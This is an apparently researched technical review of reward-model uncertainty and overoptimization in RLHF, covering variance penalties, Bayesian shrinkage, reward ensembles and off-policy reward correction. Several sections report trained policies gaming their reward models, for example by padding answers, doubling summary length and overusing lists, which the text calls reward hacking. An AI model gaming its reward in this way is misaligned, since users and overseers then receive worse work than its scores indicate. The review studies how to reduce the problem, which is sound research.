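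Under their main theorem, the variance limit never makes this risk higher than an ordinary, unweighted limit on movement would. The theorem assumes unbiased normal errors, independent across responses, with known variances. The proof leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to one, but the conclusion still holds with it, because the variance-weighted move still has the highest ratio of expected gain to standard deviation. Neither version requires probabilities to be nonnegative. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a higher average reward.

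With only two possible responses, the risk is the same under both limits. The policy can only move probability from one response to the other, so both methods move it toward the higher-scoring response and fail when that score is wrong. The variance limit reduces risk only when the policy can move in several directions with different uncertainties.

For language models, Banerjee and colleagues weight the log-ratio in the KL penalty by each score's variance, which gives the objective

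E_π[r̂(x, y) − σ²(x, y)·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

They state that the best policy for this kind of penalty is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/(βσ²)). That can't be right, because this policy depends on the level of the scores. At β = 1, the exponents for the unfamiliar and familiar responses would be 2 and 15. Subtracting 3 from both scores, which should change nothing, would turn the exponents into −1 and −15 and reverse the preference. The exact solution first subtracts a constant from all of a prompt's scores so that the probabilities add up to one. Their training code optimizes the objective directly, so the mistake shouldn't affect the experiments.

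### Repeated training runs

Most studies train one policy per method, so they can't measure the risk of a bad run. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted version in each of seven set-ups. One set-up used a GPT-2 policy and ten reward heads, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. There, the average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the weighted version, which isn't a significant difference. But the variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

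In the other six set-ups, language models judged the aesthetic value of texts written by two larger policies. Average rewards again hardly changed, while the variance between runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the weighted version. Between 18% and 48% of policies trained with ordinary PPO were worse than the starting policy, compared with 6% to 41% for the weighted version. The paper reports that this reduction was statistically significant in all seven set-ups. With 80 runs per method, however, a standard one-sided test gives p-values of about 0.2 for the three smallest reductions.

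The six set-ups with language-model judges also satisfy the theorem's assumption of unbiased errors by design. The judge gave a range for each text, the training code drew a random score from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The reward estimate could be biased only in the GPT-2 experiment.

The spread may also have been lower because the weighted policies stayed closer to the reference policy. Ordinary PPO gave the log-ratio a weight of 1, while the weighted version used σ², which averaged more than 4 for the ten reward heads on benchmark responses. A fair comparison would include ordinary PPO with the same average penalty weight.

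One result suggests that differences in variance matter. Narrowing the judges' scale from 1–100 to 1–10 made the score variances more alike across responses. Ordinary PPO's variance between runs was 4.5 times that of the weighted version on the wide scale, but only 1.8 times on the narrow one.

### One formula for several penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of each response as a probability distribution p with mean μ and variance σ². They imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice produces the effective reward

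r̃ = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal, this is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Three common ways to combine the scores of a reward ensemble correspond to special cases:

| Rule | Formula | When it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | β is very large |
| Worst case | Lowest score in the ensemble | β approaches zero |
| Uncertainty-weighted | μ − λσ² | p is normal and λ = 1/(2β) |

Developers usually tune λ by trial and error. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also subtracts a tuned multiple of an uncertainty measure, which it calculates by comparing a response's reward distribution with those of recent responses. Hahami and colleagues' formula suggests a default value for λ, but that default depends on using the same β for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty. They do this "for simplicity", although the two could differ.

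The normal approximation can fail badly when a few reward models disagree strongly with the rest. For example, if eight models score a response at 2 and two score it at −1, the mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score.

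The coefficient 1/(2β) can also be derived without an adversary, though their paper doesn't do this. If a score has a normal error with mean zero and variance σ², then exp(r̂/β) is too large by a factor of exp(σ²/(2β²)) on average. Training therefore gives uncertain responses too much weight, even though their errors average zero. Subtracting σ²/(2β) from the score removes this excess exactly.

The earlier example, in which worse responses have larger errors, shows the effect. Half of the responses are good, with true reward 1 and no error, and the other half are bad, with true reward 0 and error variance 1.

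| β | Good responses, no penalty | Good responses, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% |

The penalty prevents the collapse, and the share of good responses is the same as if the policy had trained on the true reward. But the penalty works this well only if the variance estimate is accurate. If developers estimated the variance at 0.5 instead of 1, only 50% of responses would be good at β = 0.25. Hahami and colleagues point out that with five reward models, the typical error in an estimated variance is about 71%. They don't test their formula in training.

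### Conformal intervals in group-based training

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and standardizes their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. One badly overrated response can distort the standardized scores of the whole group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8, a wordy one scores 20, and the group's mean is 9. After standardization, the good answer's score becomes −0.15 and the wordy one's becomes +1.66, so training discourages the good answer.

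Pan and colleagues train a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating. They then use conformal prediction, a method that adjusts intervals on held-out data until they contain the actual rating at a chosen rate, such as 90%. They convert the width of each interval into a noise variance and multiply the response's standardized score by

signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance),

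where the signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. The division by the group's standard deviation also changes, to the square root of the signal variance.

This reduces the influence of the wordy answer, but the good one still gets a negative value because the method subtracts the ordinary group mean. If the noise variance were 100 for the wordy answer and 1 for the other three, the wordy answer's value would be about +0.40 and the good one's about −0.22. A mean that gave less weight to noisy scores would fix this. The method also converts interval width to variance incorrectly. It divides the full width, rather than half of it, by the normal quantile, so the noise variance is four times too large under the method's assumption of normal errors.

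The intervals contain the rating at the stated rate only if new responses are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Training gradually breaks this condition because it changes the policy's responses. Guaranteeing the rate for each kind of response, rather than only on average, requires a very large held-out sample and accurate quantiles.

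Conformal intervals also differ from the variance of a score because they include the spread of individual ratings as well as uncertainty about the average. An economist's forecast interval for next year's wages likewise includes the scatter of wages around the regression line, in addition to uncertainty about the line. A response that divides raters therefore has a wide interval even if a very large sample has established its average rating precisely. If a developer wants to maximize the average rating, that disagreement is no reason to avoid the response.

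Pan and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicted ratings for the half of the test responses where its confidence was highest. On three datasets, it explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues report no results from policies trained with the method.

### Is the posterior mean enough?

A Bayesian would object to all these penalties. The training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over everything the reward might be gives

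E_π[posterior mean of r*(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The posterior mean is the expected true reward given the data and prior beliefs. A developer who wants to maximize the expected objective needs only this mean. Variance matters only because it determines how far the posterior mean lies from the estimate.

With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is the estimate divided by one plus its error variance. The unfamiliar response's estimate shrinks from 2.0 to 2.0/2 = 1.0, while the familiar response's shrinks from 1.5 to 1.5/1.1 = 1.36. The familiar response now ranks higher, even without assuming any risk aversion.

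Suppose these are the only two responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 0.5. The last column shows how far each policy's expected objective falls below the best possible, assuming the prior is right.

| Scores used in training | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Probability of familiar response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 2.00 | 1.50 | 27% | 0.17 |
| Estimates minus σ²/(2β) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 69% | Below 0.001 |
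| Posterior means | 1.00 | 1.36 | 67% | 0 |
| Posterior means minus posterior variance/(2β) | 0.50 | 1.27 | 82% | 0.03 |

A penalty on the raw estimates does almost as well as shrinkage here, but only because β happens to suit the prior. At β = 0.1, the penalty would lower the unfamiliar response's score to −3.0, whereas the posterior mean would still be 1.0. Penalizing scores that have already been shrunk counts the same uncertainty twice. Developers could do this by accident, because regularizing a reward model shrinks its weights.

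When every score in the Gaussian example is equally uncertain, a variance penalty subtracts the same amount from each score and leaves the policy unchanged, whereas shrinkage keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Hahami and colleagues' derivation shows that uncertainty alone doesn't determine the sign of the adjustment. When they average over the unknown reward in a probabilistic model of optimal behaviour, they get μ + σ²/(2β), which is a bonus for uncertainty, whereas the minus sign comes from the adversary.

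### When the prior may be wrong

The Bayesian argument depends on the prior. If poorly measured responses tend to be worse than average, a prior mean of 0 is too high for them. With a prior mean of −1, the posterior means would be 0.50 for the unfamiliar response and 1.27 for the familiar one, as in the last row of the table.

For independent normal errors, subtracting λ times the posterior variance gives the same scores as lowering the prior mean by λ times the prior variance. A variance penalty is therefore equivalent to maximizing expected reward with a more pessimistic prior. The evidence on overoptimization gives some support to such a prior, since heavily optimized responses are often worse than their scores suggest. But it doesn't justify the coefficient 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, that coefficient implies a prior mean of −5, and the quality of a response doesn't depend on the β a developer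 chooses.

Developers can estimate a prior from the data, but this has its own problems. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the instructions given to language models, fits one prior to the measured gains of all the candidates. The prior has a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. The measurement noise has a larger standard deviation, so each candidate keeps less than half of its measured distance from the mean. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, warns that such a prior is unreliable when there are few options and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest. A reward model might likewise undervalue an unusually good new kind of answer.

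A developer replacing a policy that already works well may also accept a slightly lower expected reward in return for a smaller chance that the new policy does worse. That chance depends on the variance of the difference between the two policies' rewards, even if the prior is exactly right. Banerjee and colleagues' method directly aims to reduce it.

Shrinkage and penalties both depend on the estimated error variance. If the developer estimated the unfamiliar response's error variance at 0.3 instead of 1, that response's posterior mean would be 1.54, and it would again rank above the familiar one.

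## Do reward ensembles measure and reduce first-step error?

Developers usually estimate the error variance of a reward score with a reward ensemble, which means training several reward models and using the spread of their scores as the estimate. They can also average the scores in the hope of reducing the error. An ensemble that measures error well can still be bad at reducing it, and vice versa.

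### An ensemble as a partial bootstrap

A reward ensemble is a small bootstrap of the first step if each member trains on its own resampled set of comparisons. A full bootstrap would also require training a new policy for each reward model.

In the earlier worked example, the true γ was 1, and 400 observations gave an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. Suppose that estimate was 1.05. If the economist re-estimated γ on resampled versions of her data, the results would vary around 1.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Their spread would correctly measure her uncertainty, but averaging them would not reduce the error, because the average would still be about 1.05. If she reran the regression five times on the original data, she would get 1.05 every time, so the spread would be zero even though the estimate was off by 0.05.

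Unlike this regression, a reward model comes out differently each time it is trained on the same data. The random seed sets the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training data. Averaging over seeds removes some of this randomness, but every ensemble member still learns from the same noisy comparisons.

| What differs between members | What their disagreement reflects | What they still share |
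|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Starting values of the scoring layer, order of the data | Comparisons, pretrained model |
| Resampled comparisons | Noise in the comparisons, usually plus the seed | Pretrained model |
| Pretraining seed | Differences in the features learned before fine-tuning | Comparisons, architecture, type of pretraining text |
| Scoring heads on one model | Starting values of the heads | Comparisons, features |

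With all four designs, the members also share any bias that is common among the annotators.

Training several heads on one model takes the least compute, but their disagreement is the hardest to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten linear heads on a fixed 2-billion-parameter model and found that the heads disagreed about the gap between accepted and rejected responses. They read this as meaningful variation in the learned preferences, but heads with the same features and data all fit the same logistic regression, so they can differ only because of their starting values, the data order and when training stopped. One of the ensembles in *RewardUQ* has a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point, so the developer's settings partly determine the measured uncertainty.

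### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each of K members has a reward error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive an equivalent formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding members shrinks only the second term. With five members and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.6σ² + 0.08σ², or 68% of a single member's variance. With twenty members it is 62%, and no number of members brings it below 60%.

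Five such members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also got about 1.5 for panels of four real reward models. However, they measured the errors against another learned model, and they prove that noise in such a reference model looks exactly like an error that all the members share. The true figure could therefore be higher.

Averaging didn't help the economist because each re-estimate contains the original sampling error plus an equally large one from resampling. Each re-estimate therefore has twice the original variance, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, averaging them can't reduce the variance below its original level.

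In the earlier Gaussian example, the reward error had a variance of 0.25. Averaging five ensemble members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 would reduce the variance to 0.17. At β = 0.5, optimizing the policy against this average would reduce its optimism from 0.50 to 0.34 and its regret from 0.25 to 0.17.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows without limit, the trained policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average score of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. The damage from reward error disappears in this limit if that average equals the true reward, but if the average is biased, a larger ensemble only approximates the biased average more closely.

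### What disagreement misses

The sample variance of the five members' scores is (1 − ρ)σ² on average. With a correlation of 0.6, that is 0.4σ², but the error variance of their mean score is 0.68σ². A developer who assumed the members were independent would divide 0.4σ² by five and estimate the mean's error variance as 0.08σ², which is 8.5 times too small.

An error that all the members share doesn't affect their disagreement. Suppose five reward models all overrate bulleted lists by 0.3 points. Their scores would be the same if lists really were 0.3 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any function of the response to the true reward, and subtracting it from every model's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. To tell whether the models share an error, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human labels.

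Even the part of the error that members don't share is hard to measure, because a variance estimated from five models is typically off by 71%. If two responses have the same true variance and the errors are normal, one estimate will be at least twice the other 52% of the time. Reducing the typical error to 20% would take 51 members. Scoring more responses doesn't help much, because variance estimates from the same five models tend to be off in the same direction for similar responses.

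### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 comparisons with different fine-tuning seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

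They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the mean serves only to reduce error, while the other two rules also penalize disagreement among members. With five members and normal errors, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 samples, all three rules beat single reward models. They raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules didn't.

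A percentage change in a reward score depends on where zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. These are the win rates of policies optimized with an ensemble against policies optimized with a single reward model, with 25% of labels flipped:

| Size of each reward model | Optimization | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
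| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain came from averaging. With PPO, the variance penalty added 7 to 8 points. Both the variance penalty and using the ensemble's lowest score fully prevented overoptimization in PPO with a KL weight of 0.01, but neither did without a KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

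With flipped labels, the variance among the ensemble's members grew about 2.5 times during PPO training when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. So the penalty kept the policy closer to responses on which the members agreed, and the gold scores suggest that this helped.

Label noise seems to account for much of the benefit. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) replicated the gains by averaging ten small models that took fixed features from a language model as input. The gains shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

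### Separate pretraining runs

Coste and colleagues also found that validation loss didn't show which reward models were safe to optimize. In one group of five, the model with the highest loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses didn't. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this problem on a larger scale in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

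The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they disagreed much more about selected responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above its average for unselected summaries. The gain was 1.96 points under reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 under those with different pretraining. A fine-tuning ensemble would therefore reveal an overstatement of 0.25 points, less than half of the 0.53 that separately pretrained models reveal. Neither figure includes any error that all 25 models share.

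More varied members also selected better summaries. A larger T5 reward model served as the judge, and the table shows how often it preferred the selected summary to one from the original policy:

| Reward used to choose among 64 summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One 3-billion-parameter model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. When the members were pretrained separately, the mean, the median, the lowest score and the mean minus one standard deviation all gave win rates between 88% and 90%. The lowest score and the median also depend on the arbitrary level of each model's scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues trained the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

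In reinforcement learning, true reward fell most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. But the model used to judge true reward was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Scores from a second judge, a PaLM 2 model that wasn't trained on those data, showed more overoptimization.

Some failures remained even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data contained lists, but about half of the policy's responses did after training with the ensemble or with any one of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it measured factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but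 underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers can afford five pretraining runs, or even hold five large reward models in memory during policy training. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward models with one model that had three scoring heads. Both versions used the lowest of the three scores, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true reward.

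With a single ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. Both ensembles reduced this problem and reached similar gold scores, averaged over three runs. The version with three heads also needed less memory, and its reward model was trained for one pass through the data instead of three. The shorter training may have helped by limiting memorization, so the similar scores don't prove that three heads are as varied as three models.

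Ramé and colleagues (2024) use weight averaging, which merges the ensemble members into a single model by averaging their parameters. For linear heads on the same features, this gives exactly the same scores as averaging the members' outputs, so the correlation formula still applies. For whole networks, the scores can differ. Scoring a response with the merged model takes no more compute than with one reward model, but it provides no measure of disagreement among the members. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about the distribution of rewards in return for robustness. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the method has combined only models with the same pretraining, so any errors from pretraining remain.

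### Does disagreement predict reward error?

Later work has compared ensembles with other measures of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tested four methods:

- an ensemble of small neural-network heads on a fixed language model
- an ensemble that fine-tunes small sets of added parameters throughout the model
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single model and rescores the response
- a Bayesian linear head, which calculates the variance from the features of the compared responses, much as the Fisher information does

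The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs. Their main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes.

The Bayesian head did best in most settings but worse than the ensemble of small heads on one dataset. So a single model with a variance formula can match or beat an ensemble at measuring uncertainty, just as an economist can use the Murphy–Topel formula instead of a bootstrap. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

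All four methods looked well calibrated in the detailed checks, with errors below 0.01 for their confidence bounds. This is a weak test, because an error counts only when the observed preference rate falls outside the bounds, so a method that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would have no error. When Pan and colleagues used uncertainty to select reliable predictions, ensembles generally did better than random selection, but their results varied between datasets and measures.

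These tests used fixed datasets, but a variance penalty has to work on the responses of an optimized policy, and there is less evidence that it does. Coste and colleagues showed that disagreement grows as the policy trains, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of the policy's responses become less alike. Both results show that disagreement reflects how far the policy has moved, but not that it identifies which of the policy's responses the reward model overrates. It failed to identify the overrated lists and long summaries.

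*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. When the models predicted one step ahead in familiar situations, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual error. The correlation was weaker for predictions further ahead. When the researchers pooled all the steps, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did, because disagreement and error both grew over time. Similarly, disagreement between reward models could rise along with reward error over a training run, even if it were useless for comparing two answers to the same prompt.

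Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to reward error. They suspected this was because the ensemble's members shared a pretrained model.

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an exact check of the answer supplies the true reward. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for 37% of the problems. The answer with the highest mean score across the reward models was correct for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% when the best single reward model chose. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any model, or applying an uncertainty penalty, each gave 10.8%. None of these alternatives differed significantly from the mean, but with so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

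Across all combinations of the five models, the full ensemble found correct answers for 2.8 percentage points more problems than single models did on average. It also clearly reduced how much the selected answer's score overstated its quality. Using the models' disagreement as well as their average added no measurable improvement in this test.

### Would a larger model or more comparisons do as well?

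Comparing five reward models with one of the same size favours the ensemble, because it uses five times as much computing power. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, between five smaller models and one larger one. These are win rates for best-of-n sampling with the mean score:

| Task and sizes | Five smaller, same pretraining | Five smaller, separate pretraining | One larger |
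|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million vs 770 million | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 770 million vs 3 billion | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million vs 770 million | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue, 770 million vs 3 billion | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

The larger model beat the ensemble with shared pretraining in all four cases, though narrowly in one. The five smaller models had more parameters in total. Separate pretraining made the ensemble competitive at the larger sizes. The results were similar with reinforcement learning. At the best KL penalty for each, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models gave a higher true reward for summaries than one 3-billion-parameter model (2.04 against 1.73) and about the same for dialogue (2.29 against 2.32). With shared pretraining, the ensemble did slightly worse on both tasks.

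Ensembles may become more competitive as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's avoidable prediction error into a part that depends on disagreement between models, which averaging removes, and a part that remains. In one family of ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds, making the models ten times larger reduced the first part by about 37% and the second by about 48%, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the error. For a fixed total number of parameters, ensembles became competitive with a single model at larger scales.

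However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree less the longer they train together before separating. In most reward ensembles, the members separate only after pretraining, when nearly all their training is over. The study also measured text prediction, not prediction of human preferences.

Developers could also spend the money on more comparisons. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.6, 0.15 of the error variance of 0.25 is shared between members and 0.10 is specific to each. Assume that the specific part comes from the random seed and doesn't depend on the amount of data. The remaining variance, which at β = 0.5 is also the regret, would then be:

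| | Shared part is noise in the comparisons | Shared part is bias |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Five models | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| One model, twice the comparisons | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Five models, twice the comparisons | 0.095 | 0.17 |

If the shared part of the error is noise, doubling the number of comparisons helps about as much as training five models, and doing both helps more than either alone. Coste and colleagues likewise found that ensembles still helped when there was more data or the reward models were larger.

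A single reward model benefits most from more comparisons when it can train on all of them. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated training, pooling the comparisons worked best, and averaging several reward models' scores gave no significant gain over using only the latest model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, combining scores nearly matched pooling by the fourth round, but it required running several reward models throughout policy training.

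## What if the reward model is biased where the policy goes?

Larger ensembles and larger batches of comparisons reduce a reward model's noise but not its bias. A policy can exploit this bias to score well without being good, which developers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues describe this as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

### Three errors that survive more data

First, the reward model may be unable to represent r*, as when Bastani and colleagues fit a straight line to an outcome that rises and then drops.

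Second, a feature such as length may stand in for quality. Annotators may overvalue long answers, or the longer answers in the data may tend to be better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* writes such a score as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality, s is the irrelevant feature and α is the weight on quality. The score tracks quality well as long as q and s rise and fall together.

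Third, the policy may write responses unlike any that annotators compared. Their scores then depend on how the reward model happens to extrapolate.

Economists call measurement error classical if it is unrelated to the true value, and nonclassical if it is related. The difference matters here because, as before, optimization raises true reward only while true reward has a positive covariance with the score:

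Cov(r*, r̂) = Var(r*) + Cov(r*, δ).

True reward can therefore fall only if the error is nonclassical and the last term is negative enough to outweigh Var(r*).

Suppose the reward model is the best least-squares fit to r* on the compared responses. Its error is then uncorrelated with its score on those responses, so Cov(r*, δ) = −Var(δ) and the whole expression equals the variance of the score. Optimization therefore helps at first, even if the model is badly misspecified, but this is not guaranteed once the policy has moved. With a proxy feature, the error may be positively correlated with quality at the start, so the reward model looks better than it is until the policy starts padding its answers. For unfamiliar responses, the covariance can have either sign, and the comparisons provide little evidence about which.

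### When does bias matter more than noise?

Battaglia and colleagues work out when errors in an AI-generated variable are large enough to invalidate a regression. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, but bias doesn't, so they measure the importance of bias by κ, √n times the rate of measurement error. If κ is close to zero, a researcher can treat the variable as ordinary data. Otherwise, the usual confidence interval has about the right width but the wrong centre.

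Yes-or-no labels always have nonclassical error. A classifier can only mislabel a true 1 as 0 or a true 0 as 1, so the error is negatively correlated with the truth. Under the paper's assumptions, the bias from a small error rate is proportional to the share of observations that are false positives.

In one simulation, a classifier mislabels 1.2% of 25,000 observations, and the true coefficient is 2. If half of the mistakes are false positives, κ is about 0.95 and the estimate settles near 1.95. The standard error is about 0.014, so the estimate is about 3.5 standard errors too low, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 5% of the time. In the same study's analysis of wages in online job advertisements, a language model identified remote jobs, and for most occupations the uncorrected estimate lay outside the corrected confidence interval.

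Their first correction estimates the false-positive rate from a sample that people have checked and uses it to adjust the coefficient. The checked sample can be a small fraction of the data, provided it grows faster than √n. In the simulation it has 1,000 observations, which would include only about six false positives. This leaves the correction uncertain by about 0.02, more than the original standard error, so the researchers recommend widening the interval. Their second correction estimates the hidden variable and the regression together, which requires a complete probability model of the documents, the hidden variable and the outcome.

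The bias in a policy's reported score grows relative to the sampling error as more responses are scored. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are 0.02 too high on average. The bias is a fifth of the standard error with 100 responses and 20 times the standard error with a million.

The correction formulas are harder to apply here. They assume that the errors are uncorrelated with the regression's other explanatory variables, but policy training moves toward whatever features the reward model overrates. The checked sample must also have the same error rate as the rest of the data, so labels on the reference policy's responses don't measure the error on the trained policy's responses. Joint estimation helps little because the policy's new responses have no outcomes that could reveal their true reward.

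### The best reward model depends on the policy

In the wage study, the second step takes the years and their inflation rates as given, whereas policy training determines which responses the reward model has to score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem with exponentially reweighted responses.

Let z be a response's length, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and suppose it is normally distributed. True reward is 2z − z², so the best length is one standard deviation above average. The reward model can only fit a straight line. For responses with mean length m and a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2 − 2m:

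| Mean length m | Best-fitting slope | True gain over reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −6 | −8 |

With unlimited data from the reference policy, the reward model's fitted slope is 2. Training against that slope at β = 1 moves the mean length to 2. The reward model predicts a gain of 4, but the true gain is zero. The best-fitting slope for the new policy's responses is −2, so the reward model's slope now has the wrong sign.

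Refitting the line would fix the direction, but the next round could still overshoot. If the developer makes the current policy the new reference and trains at β = 1 again, the mean length goes back to 0. At β = 4, it would instead move from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three rounds, approaching the best length.

None of this happens if the reward model can represent r*, because the same parameters then fit best for every policy, given enough variation in the data. A target that changes with the policy is therefore a consequence of the first kind of error.

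### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model for the current policy without collecting any new labels. Their method, OCRM, works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons of the starting policy's responses and train a reward model as usual.
2. Train the policy against it, for 100,000 sampled responses in the language-model experiments.
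3. Give each old comparison the weight π(y_w|x)π(y_l|x) / (π_ref(y_w|x)π_ref(y_l|x)), where π is the current policy and π_ref the original one.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, multiplying each one's loss by its weight.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's estimate of expected reward, and continue training. Repeat from step 3 as needed.

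With exact weights and enough data, the reward model approaches the best one available for the current policy. The error bound is proportional to W/√n, where W is the largest weight and n is the number of comparisons, so a maximum weight of 100 requires 10,000 times as many comparisons as a maximum weight of 1 for the same guarantee. The guarantee covers only the reward model's loss, not whether the policy will reach the optimum.

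In a two-dimensional toy problem with a very small reward model, exact weights worked well. Ordinary training stalled, while three rounds of OCRM came close to the best policy. The language-model experiments used about 278,000 comparisons labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model, which also judged the results. These are win rates against the datasets' own responses:

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | OCRM, three rounds |
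|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows is from a single run. Retraining the reward model increased the total time for the 1-billion-parameter model by 19%. The method also beat ordinary training, 70.4% to 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

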